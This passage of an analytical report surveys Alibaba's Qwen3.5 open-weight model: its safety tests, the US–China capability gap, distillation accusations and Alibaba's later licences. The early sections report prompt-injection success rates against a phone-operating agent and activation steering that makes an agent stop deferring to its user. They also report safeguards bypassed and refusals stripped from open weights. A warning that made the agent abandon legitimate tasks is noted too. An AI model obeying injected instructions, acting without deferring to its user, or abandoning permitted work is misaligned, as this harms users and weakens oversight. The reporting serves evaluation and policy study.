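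They also added a warning to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request), telling the agent not to trust what it read in the apps. Attacks on Qwen3.5 then succeeded in 37.0 per cent of cases. The warning mostly made the agent give up. The number of tasks it abandoned after resisting the attack rose from 2 to 20, while the number it completed safely rose only from 58 to 60. If Qwen3.5 is operating a phone with access to money or private messages, other protections are needed as well, such as requiring the user to approve every payment.

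### Steering behaviour inside a smaller model

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) used the open weights of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to try to control five of the model's traits as an agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference to the user.

Yap first trained nine sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, here of 8,192 or 16,384 features. Yap then wrote 1,520 pairs of prompts, one meant to bring out a trait strongly and the other weakly, and fitted a simple formula, called a probe, that used the features to tell them apart. The last step was to translate the probe's weights back into the model's own vectors and add the result while the model ran:

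v = Wᵀw

x′ = x + αv

Here w holds the probe's weight for each feature, W is the matrix that turns features back into the model's vectors, and v is the resulting steering vector. Steering changes a token's vector at one layer from x to x′, and α sets the strength of the change. The model's weights stay the same.

Yap tested the vectors on 50 scenarios, running each once without steering and once under each of 35 steering conditions, for 1,800 runs in total. The model could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user. Without steering, it asked the user 1.04 times per scenario on average and used the other tools 0.30 times. With the autonomy vector at α = 2, it asked the user 0.12 times and used the other tools 2.10 times. At α = 5, it stopped using tools altogether.

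Yap's five vectors each targeted a different trait, but all of them made the model ask the user less often. Yap concludes that a single axis, from acting independently to deferring to the user, underlies the five traits. The vectors are nearly perpendicular, so several different changes inside the model lead to similar behaviour.

The evidence for a single axis is weaker than it looks. Yap counted a run as deferential if the model asked the user and as autonomous if it never did, so the two measures had to move in opposite directions. A run in which the model used no tools also counted as autonomous. This inflates the effect of the persistence and risk vectors, which mostly made the model stop asking the user without taking any other action. Yap acknowledges that the two measures are opposites by definition, that the study used few scenarios, and that it lacked a comparison with a simpler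 steering method.

The risk probe predicted risk-taking as well as the tool-use probe predicted tool use, but steering with the risk vector did not make the model act more boldly. A pattern that predicts a behaviour may therefore not cause it. Steering also had no detectable effect when Yap applied it only while the model was writing. This suggests that whether the model asks or acts is determined while it reads the prompt, so a monitor may need to check it at that stage.

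*TrustMI* (2026) tested how steering affects attacks on two other small models. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 14.3 per cent of the time against Qwen3.5-9B and 33.6 per cent against Qwen3.5-27B. Steering the 27B model in one direction cut its rate to 7.1 per cent, and moderate steering in the opposite direction raised it to 42.0 per cent. Neither study included the 397B model, whose rates could be higher or lower.

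### The argument over open weights

Alibaba can watch for misuse of Qwen3.5-Plus, which it hosts, suspend accounts, and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. But it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of the open-weight model or recall them, and users can remove those copies' refusals. Even unaltered safeguards may be weak. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past those of another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98 to 100 per cent of the time.

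Open weights also have safety benefits. Yap's whole project cost about $250 in rented computing and didn't need Alibaba's permission. Yang and colleagues could test the model without a host's filters affecting the answers. Users with their own copy can keep sensitive data in-house and avoid depending on one supplier.

VentureBeat reported that companies and researchers value the base versions of the smaller Qwen3.5 models because these lack the refusals that later training adds. That makes them easier to adapt to specialized jobs, including harmful ones.

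Behavioural tests have given mixed results on whether open models are less safe than closed ones in ordinary use. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), open-weight models took unsafe actions in 36.5 to 52.0 per cent of cases, compared with 16.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ranked the open-weight GLM-5.1 ahead of several closed models and behind only the Claude series.

The danger of releasing a model depends largely on what it lets people do that they could not do before. CAISI, the US government centre, has evaluated other Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but does not appear to have published a report on Qwen3.5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's overall capabilities level with GPT-5.2 and its hacking ability level with Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 has been free to download since June, so Qwen3.5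 probably adds little to what a skilled attacker can do now. But the same reasoning could be used to excuse every release that is slightly weaker than the last, and it does not show that the risk was small in February, when Qwen3.5 was released.

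## Where did the release leave the competition between China and the United States?

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B kept Alibaba near the front of a crowded group of Chinese open-weight developers, but two Chinese rivals had stronger open models, and the best closed American models were ahead of all three. Most estimates since then put the leading Chinese or open models four to eight months behind the leading American ones. In the same period, the US government put Alibaba on a list of companies with military links, accused it of copying American models and further restricted Chinese access to chips.

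### The launches of early 2026

ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 two days before Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Most of the other dates in this table come from Epoch AI:

| Date (2026) | Model | Developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Open |
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | Closed |
| 11 February | GLM-5 | Zhipu | Open |
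| 14 February | Doubao 2.0 | ByteDance | Closed |
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | Open |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Closed |

Alibaba's launch comparison was slightly out of date from the start because Anthropic had replaced Claude Opus 4.5 eleven days earlier. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro three days after the launch.

The Decoder also lists MiniMax's M2.5 and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 among the new Chinese models. Ernie has 2.4 trillion parameters and was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Arena website. DeepSeek's next large model was late.

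Much of this contest was among Chinese companies. The three highest-scoring open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index that week, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, were all Chinese, so a developer who wanted the best open model was choosing among Chinese suppliers. Alibaba was also competing for users in China, where its Qwen app's main rivals were Doubao and DeepSeek.

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns near the top. CAISI had noticed the growing depth of China's field in November 2025. That depth limits what the United States can achieve by acting against any single company. If Alibaba had stopped publishing weights in February, developers could still have downloaded two stronger Chinese models.

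### Open and closed models on one scale

Epoch AI's capability index puts open and closed models on a single scale. These scores are from May 2026, for models available when Alibaba released Qwen3.5. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, represents the open American models:

| Type | Model | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, American | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 153.1 to 164.2 |
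| Closed, American | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 152.4 to 163.1 |
| Open, Chinese | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
| Open, Chinese | GLM-5 | 146.6 | 143.9 to 153.0 |
| Open, Chinese | Qwen3.5-Plus | 146.1 | 143.0 to 153.0 |
| Open, American | gpt-oss-120b | 140.8 | 135.3 to 148.0 |

Kimi K2.5 was 7.7 points below the best closed American model and 7.4 points above gpt-oss-120b. The order of the three Chinese models is uncertain because their ranges overlap almost completely. Epoch AI later gave Qwen3.5-Plus a score of 147, probably because it recalculates the index as new results come in.

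By November 2026, Qwen3.5-Plus had fallen from about 10 points behind the leader to 26 points behind. This reflects the model's age more than China's position, because Chinese developers had released much stronger open models by then. CAISI (2026) judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and beat GLM-5.2 in joint hacking tests by the American and British governments.

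Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models in the tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 real flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so for 20 on average.

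Open American models remained the weakest group. In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly concluded that the United States had no open-weight alternative with competitive price and performance. That may be changing, as Artificial Analysis added Muse Spark Open to one of its tests that month, which appears from its name to be an open version of Meta's Muse Spark. Epoch AI had scored the original at 155.1, close to the best closed models of February.

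### How researchers calculate a gap in months

A gap in months is the time between the leading models reaching a certain score and the trailing model matching it. Their scores are rarely identical, so researchers have to choose how to match them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes three ways to do this. Researchers can use the leading model that scored just above the trailing one, which makes the gap too short, or the one that scored just below, which makes it too long. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth lines to both groups and measure the distance between them.

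With Epoch AI's scores, the three methods give these results for Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2. The last row uses a straight line between two models as a simple substitute for a fitted trend:

| Method | Match among American models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Next model above | GPT-5 (150.0), 7 August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| Next model below | Grok 4 (147.4), 9 July 2025 | 6.6 months |
| Line between the two | 148.2, about 18 July 2025 | 6.3 months |

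Uncertainty in the scores affects the estimated gap more than the choice of method does. The first American model to score above Qwen3.5-Plus was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, ten months before Qwen3.5. But at the top of its uncertainty range, Qwen3.5-Plus would score 153.0, and the first American model above that was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released three months before Qwen3.5.

The choice of tests matters too. CAISI estimates ability with a formula from educational testing:

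p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fits θ and δ to the results of many models on many tasks, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore solve it about three-quarters of the time.

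By this measure, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was only about two months behind. It was almost level with Opus 4.6 in mathematics, but solved only 32 per cent of CAISI's hacking tasks, compared with 46 per cent for Opus 4.6. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran its own hacking tests and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which had been released five months earlier.

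Published estimates also differ in whether they compare Chinese models with American ones or open models with closed ones. The last row of the table is a finding by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Source | Date | Trailing group | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open models | 3 months |
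| Epoch AI | December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open models since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open models, hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Chinese open models | 4 months |

The estimates show no clear trend across all tasks. UK AISI reports that the gap has narrowed in hacking, where open models had been 6 to 10 months behind in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap for open models widened slightly over a similar period.

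Gaps in per cent are harder to interpret. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between the two countries "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October and called it the lowest on record, so the two figures probably come from different measures.

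If the Stanford figure compares Arena ratings, as in earlier editions, a 2.7 per cent gap at a rating of 1,500 is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage itself means little because Arena ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage gap without changing the predicted votes.

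### Why release the weights for free?

The first likely reason is cloud sales, because a developer who tries the free model may later pay for the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus. In March 2026, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), an analysis of China's strategy. The analysis reports that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software and that the government subsidizes their access to models through APIs. Both conditions favour companies that give a model away and charge for running it.

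The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, because only Alibaba could know how many paying customers started with the free weights. Open weights also help its competitors, since any hosting company can sell access to the same model.

A second reason is adoption abroad, for which there is more evidence. Luong describes a loop in which wide use of a model leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, other developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, the largest such collection on Hugging Face. DeepSeek built some of the small versions of its R1 model on Qwen2.5. According to the House committees, China's State Council has directed the country to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

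The loop is weaker for downloaded copies, however, because Alibaba cannot see how people use them. It learns only from its own hosted service and from what users publish or report. Luong's argument is stronger for factories, delivery networks and robots inside China, where cheap models help companies collect industrial data that American developers would struggle to obtain.

The third reason is the shortage of advanced chips. Users who download a model supply their own hardware, so Alibaba can reach them without using its own processors. Luong's figures show a large gap in computing power between the two countries in 2025. Training xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 33 times the estimate for Qwen3-Max. Four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Estimates for China ranged from under $40 billion for its main cloud companies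 to $98 billion for the whole country.

Scarce chips cannot fully explain why Chinese developers release open models. ByteDance works under the same American chip controls but kept Doubao 2.0 closed, and Alibaba itself kept Qwen3-Max closed. Luong does not settle whether China's developers chose openness or adopted it out of necessity.

### Downloads and use by country

In March 2026, Qwen was the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, according to Luong. The News reported that Chinese models, including those from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, also led the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

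These rankings show that Chinese models were popular, but they do not give each country's share of downloads. That share would also depend on how researchers count derived models. If a German company fine-tunes Qwen and publishes the result under a new name, its downloads could count as German or Chinese. The House committees point out that developers can adapt and rename a model without disclosing where it came from, which makes actual use harder to trace.

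The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. A US government website used Qwen to search public comments on regulations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US agency used Chinese AI model as Washington warns of tech threat*. The site went offline in September. None of these reports shows that the user had chosen the 397B model.

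### Alibaba on the Pentagon's list

The US Defense Department keeps a list of companies it considers linked to China's military, known as the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 law. On 13 February 2026, three days before the release of Qwen3.5, the department added Alibaba to the list, then withdrew the new version minutes later without explanation, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026). President Trump was expected to visit China in April.

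The department listed Alibaba again in June, and this time the listing stood. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's US-traded shares fell by only 1 per cent that day. The list has few immediate legal effects. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* explains that the department cannot sign or renew direct contracts with listed companies from 30 June 2026, and that a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later.

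The listing does not stop private companies from using Qwen3.5. The contract ban clearly covers Alibaba's cloud services, but its effect on the open weights is less clear, because anyone can use them without buying anything from Alibaba.

### Accusations of copying American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it on their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build rival ones. Anthropic first accused Chinese companies of distilling its models on a large scale in February 2026, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax but not Alibaba, according to Fortune (2026).

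In a letter dated 10 June and seen by Reuters (2026), Anthropic alleged that people linked to Alibaba and its Qwen lab used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. The alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, so it cannot have contributed to the weights Alibaba published in February.

After the release, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Alibaba had distilled several Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve the Qwen family's software engineering, customer service and other skills. The alleged distillation could plausibly have contributed to Qwen3.5, which was the next major Qwen release and which Alibaba advertised for both coding and agent skills. However, the agencies do not single out Qwen3.5, and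 Alibaba has not disclosed its training data.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's letter, and had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published its own report. That report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a standard technique and accused Anthropic of trying to block competitors. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but that does not make its figures for the number of accounts false. Tian's defence also does not address the alleged fake accounts.

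Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorized distillation.

### Chip controls and remote access

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

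This will probably slow the development of new Chinese models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. Both are forecasts made within weeks of the rule.

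The rule cannot affect the Qwen3.5 weights that people have already downloaded, and the model also runs on Chinese chips. Luong notes that export controls target the computing power needed to train leading models but do little to stop China from using existing open models in its factories and collecting data there.

### Risk or public good?

The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese AI models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear the same will happen with AI. They add that an attacker can strip the safeguards from an open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

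They also object to developers influencing a model's answers. For example, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen would not discuss the Tiananmen Square crackdown.

People who see open models as a public good stress the benefits to users. In a discussion at Brookings, a Washington research institute, the speaker cited lower prices, more control and the freedom to adapt a model. Other developers benefit too. Luong writes that Chinese laboratories have contributed advances in design and training that are now industry standards. Researchers also needed the weights to study the layers of the smaller Qwen3.5 models.

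The two sides disagree most about dependence. A telephone company with Huawei equipment relies on Huawei for parts and updates, but a company with a copy of Qwen3.5 can keep using it under an irrevocable licence even if relations with China collapse. The Huawei comparison is therefore weak for this model. It is stronger for companies that expect a free successor every few months, because Alibaba can change the licence of its next model or keep it closed. The House committees report that some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

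Some critics of dependence on China want the United States to compete by building better open models. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends more support for American open models, incentives for permissive licences and adjusted export controls. In September, Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees' first recommendation is also to build an American alternative.

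## Did Alibaba keep its strongest models open afterwards?

Alibaba has kept releasing open-weight models, but as of 5 December 2026 none of its later flagships was open-weight, permissively licensed and multimodal, as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, but they don't support image input, and the license sets conditions for large hosting businesses. It kept the next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. The later models that clearly meet all three criteria are far smaller, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

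### Lin's departure and the Token Hub

Junyang Lin, Qwen's technical lead, resigned in early March 2026, little more than two weeks after the release. Lin was the third executive to leave Alibaba that year. The departure raised fears that Alibaba would turn away from research and open releases. The company responded that it would continue its focus on open source, which it could do by releasing only small models.

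Later in March, Alibaba announced a new business unit, Alibaba Token Hub, under the company's chief executive, Eddie Wu. The unit took in the laboratory that develops the Qwen models, led by Zhou Jingren, and the business that sells access to models, so both report to Wu.

Alibaba announced the unit after Lin resigned, so the announcement cannot have prompted the resignation, though earlier planning for the unit could have. Lin founded a new AI company, which Tencent was backing by August. None of this establishes why Lin left or whether Lin disagreed with Alibaba about open weights.

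### The releases in order

These are the main general-purpose models that followed, with Qwen3.5 for comparison:

| Date (2026) | Model | Total / active parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion / 17 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| April | Qwen3.6-Plus | not given | Closed |
| April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion / 3 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| May | Qwen3.7-Max | not given | Closed |
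| June | Qwen3.7-Plus | 397 billion / 17 billion | Closed |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | Open, Qwen3.8-Max licence |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion / all | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| 26 August | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion / 6 billion | Open, Qwen Community License |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion / 71 billion | Closed |
| 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion / 3 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 |

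Qwen3.7-Plus is the closest thing to a direct successor. The Next Web's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) gives it the same total and active parameter counts as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and it also accepts images and video. In June, Alibaba sold access to it without publishing the weights. Qwen3.7-Max was also closed, and QwenCloud, Alibaba's site for selling model access, offered it for text only.

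Alibaba seems to have published no Qwen3.7 weights. On the model card for the open Qwen3.8 flagship, Qwen lists the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 series as predecessors, but not Qwen3.7.

### The flagship that Alibaba opened in part

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 in July and promised to release its weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* that it was the first Qwen model with more than a trillion parameters to handle images and video as well as text. The hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, went on sale on 3 August. Nine days later, Alibaba released the weights as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the first time it had opened a model from its Max line.

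The downloadable model accepts only text. It also has to reason before every answer, while users of the hosted version can turn reasoning off. Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the lack of vision, because the hosted version already had it and Alibaba included it in the open Qwen3.8-27B two days later. At the launch, Alibaba (2026) said that the hosted Qwen3.8-Max ranked higher on Arena's vision list (second) than on its text list (fifth).

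Few people could run it in any case, because its 2.4 trillion parameters take up 4.8 terabytes at two bytes each, six times as much as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The sample command in vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* spreads the model over 16 processors in two servers, although a 4-bit version runs on eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

### What the new licences require

According to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026), the Qwen3.8-Max licence requires a company in either of two businesses to get a separate commercial licence once its aggregate revenue passes $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. One business is "model as a service", which means giving other people access to run or fine-tune a model. The other is an "AI work assistant", a product mainly for coding or office work.

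Accounts differ on which revenue counts towards the threshold. Forkast and eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* describe it as the revenue of the whole business, whereas *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes it as revenue from services built on the model. A cloud company with billions in sales and a small Qwen service would need a separate licence from the start under the first reading, but might never need one under the second.

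Two weeks later, Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on stricter terms. A user posted the text of its licence, Qwen Community License 1.0, on Qwen's page for the model. It has no revenue threshold for the two kinds of business:

| | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-Max licence | Qwen Community License 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access to the model | Allowed | Separate licence above $50 million a year | Separate licence at any revenue |
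| Selling a coding or office assistant | Allowed | Separate licence above $50 million a year | Separate licence at any revenue |
| Showing the model's name in a product | Not required | Above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Above the same limits |

A start-up with annual revenue of $2 million may freely sell API access to Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B but has to negotiate with Alibaba before offering Flash-Next. A bank that runs Flash-Next only for its own staff needs no separate licence. Neither does a company that sells a translation tool built on Flash-Next, as long as it has no hosting or assistant business.

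The smaller model may have tighter terms because many more companies can afford to host a model with 6 billion active parameters, and those companies could compete with Alibaba's cloud.

The new terms may also matter to European users. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of models under a free and open-source licence from two documentation duties, but one of its recitals excludes components that a developer monetizes. The Next Web argues that Flash-Next may therefore not qualify for the exemption.

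### Qwen4-Max and the small Qwen4

Alibaba put Qwen4-Max on general sale on 16 November, after a limited preview that began on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The model accepts images and video. It came first on 4 of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. On Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max.

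The announcement of Qwen4-Max does not mention releasing the weights, and after nineteen days they are still not available to download. The delay alone would mean little. The lack of a promise is better evidence that Alibaba intends to keep the model closed, because Alibaba promised the weights of Qwen3.8 before the hosted model went on sale.

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without open weights. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max were also closed, and Qwen3.8 is the only Max model with open weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) therefore overstates the change when it contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships.

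Alibaba did promise open versions of smaller Qwen4 models, and released the first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model takes text, images and video, has a context window of more than a million tokens, and is licensed under Apache 2.0.

According to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), the small model scored 25 on Artificial Analysis's index, 5 points more than Qwen3.8-27B, at about a sixth of the cost per task. A 3-bit version runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, which some consumer computers have. The model is weaker on some harder work, scoring 16.1 on the coding test FrontierCode, compared with 27.1 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

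People who want a free multimodal model are therefore better off than they were in February, since Qwen3.8-27B far outscored the 397B model. But Alibaba no longer gives away a model of the size it sells as its best.

### Which design choices survived?

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is essentially a larger version of Qwen3.5's design. It repeats the same four-layer block of Gated DeltaNet and full attention 23 times instead of 15, and keeps 512 experts per layer and the same vocabulary size.

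| | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60 | 92 |
| Length of each token's vector | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Share of parameters active per token | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| KV cache per token, at 16 bits | 30,720 bytes | 94,208 bytes |

The last row follows from the dimensions on the model card. Each of the 23 full-attention layers stores four keys and four values of 256 numbers per token, or 4,096 bytes, and

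23 × 4,096 = 94,208 bytes

A text of 1,010,000 tokens would therefore need about 95 gigabytes of cache, compared with 31 for Qwen3.5. In a model this large, full attention still takes a lot of memory even when only a quarter of the layers use it.

To address this, Qwen4 keeps linear attention in part of the network but replaces full attention with sparse attention, in which the model processes each token using selected parts of the earlier text instead of all of it. Alibaba tried sparse attention in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which selects small blocks of tokens. The risk is that the model skips a relevant block.

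Alibaba also changed how information moves between layers, adding a gate in Flash-Next that controls what passes on.

The third change is an n-gram embedding, an extra table whose rows the model looks up using short fragments of text. Reading a few rows takes almost no calculation, so the table adds parameters without adding much computation per token. The Next Web points out that this also makes the table easier to move off chips that are short of memory, which is useful for a company with limited access to the best chips.

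These tables make model names less informative about total size. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 57 billion parameters in all, with 35 billion in its language model, 20 billion in the n-gram table and 2 billion in its multi-token prediction module. For Flash-Next, SemiAnalysis counts 125 billion in the main model, 51 billion in the table and 4 billion for multi-token prediction.

The Qwen4 models kept Qwen3.5's sparse-expert design but changed the numbers. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 256 experts and uses eight of them per token, plus a shared one. Qwen4-Max activates about 3 per cent of its parameters, less than Qwen3.5 did. Both models are also natively multimodal, as Qwen3.5 was, so Alibaba withheld a feature it was continuing to develop when it left vision out of the open Qwen3.8 flagship.

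### Selling access or retreating from openness?

The commercial explanation is that Alibaba gives away small models to win developers and charges for the large ones. The new licences fit this explanation closely, because they leave most companies free to build on the models but restrict those that would sell the same things as Alibaba. The Community License names Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork as examples of AI work assistants. Forkast also reads the Qwen3.8-Max terms as protection for Alibaba's platform.

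Alibaba also has a growing business to protect. Alibaba Cloud reported that Wu expected annual recurring revenue from model and application services to pass 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, in the June quarter. If Alibaba's flagship model is open, other companies can host it and take some of those sales.

Small models bring Alibaba most of the benefits of openness at less risk to those sales. Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derived models across the Qwen family, eWeek reports. Few developers can modify a model that fills two servers, so keeping Qwen4-Max closed will probably reduce this activity only slightly.

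Qwen3.7-Plus is the best evidence that Alibaba retreated from open releases. In February, Alibaba released the weights of a multimodal model with 397 billion parameters, but four months later it withheld the weights of Qwen3.7-Plus, which is the same size. Neither of its larger open models since then, the Qwen3.8 flagship and Flash-Next, uses the Apache 2.0 license. This is a loss for any hosting company that built its business on Qwen3.5.

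But Alibaba's openness has varied rather than steadily declined. It kept Qwen3-Max closed while Lin still led the technical work, and in 2024 it released the largest open Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models under its own licence and most of the smaller ones under Apache 2.0. In August 2026, it opened a model far larger than any it had opened before. Competition may explain that exception, since Alibaba promised the weights only days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. If so, whether Alibaba opens its strongest models depends partly on what its rivals release.

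The commercial explanation fits this record better than a general retreat from open weights does, because a company abandoning them would have little reason to publish Qwen4-35B-A3B within three weeks of its new flagship. Alibaba could still add restrictions for commercial reasons if it finds that mid-sized models also compete with its cloud. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models will be opened one after another. The licence on the medium-sized ones will be a better sign of Alibaba's direction than the number of releases, because Apache 2.0 would reverse the course it took with Flash-Next, while the Community License would confirm that course.
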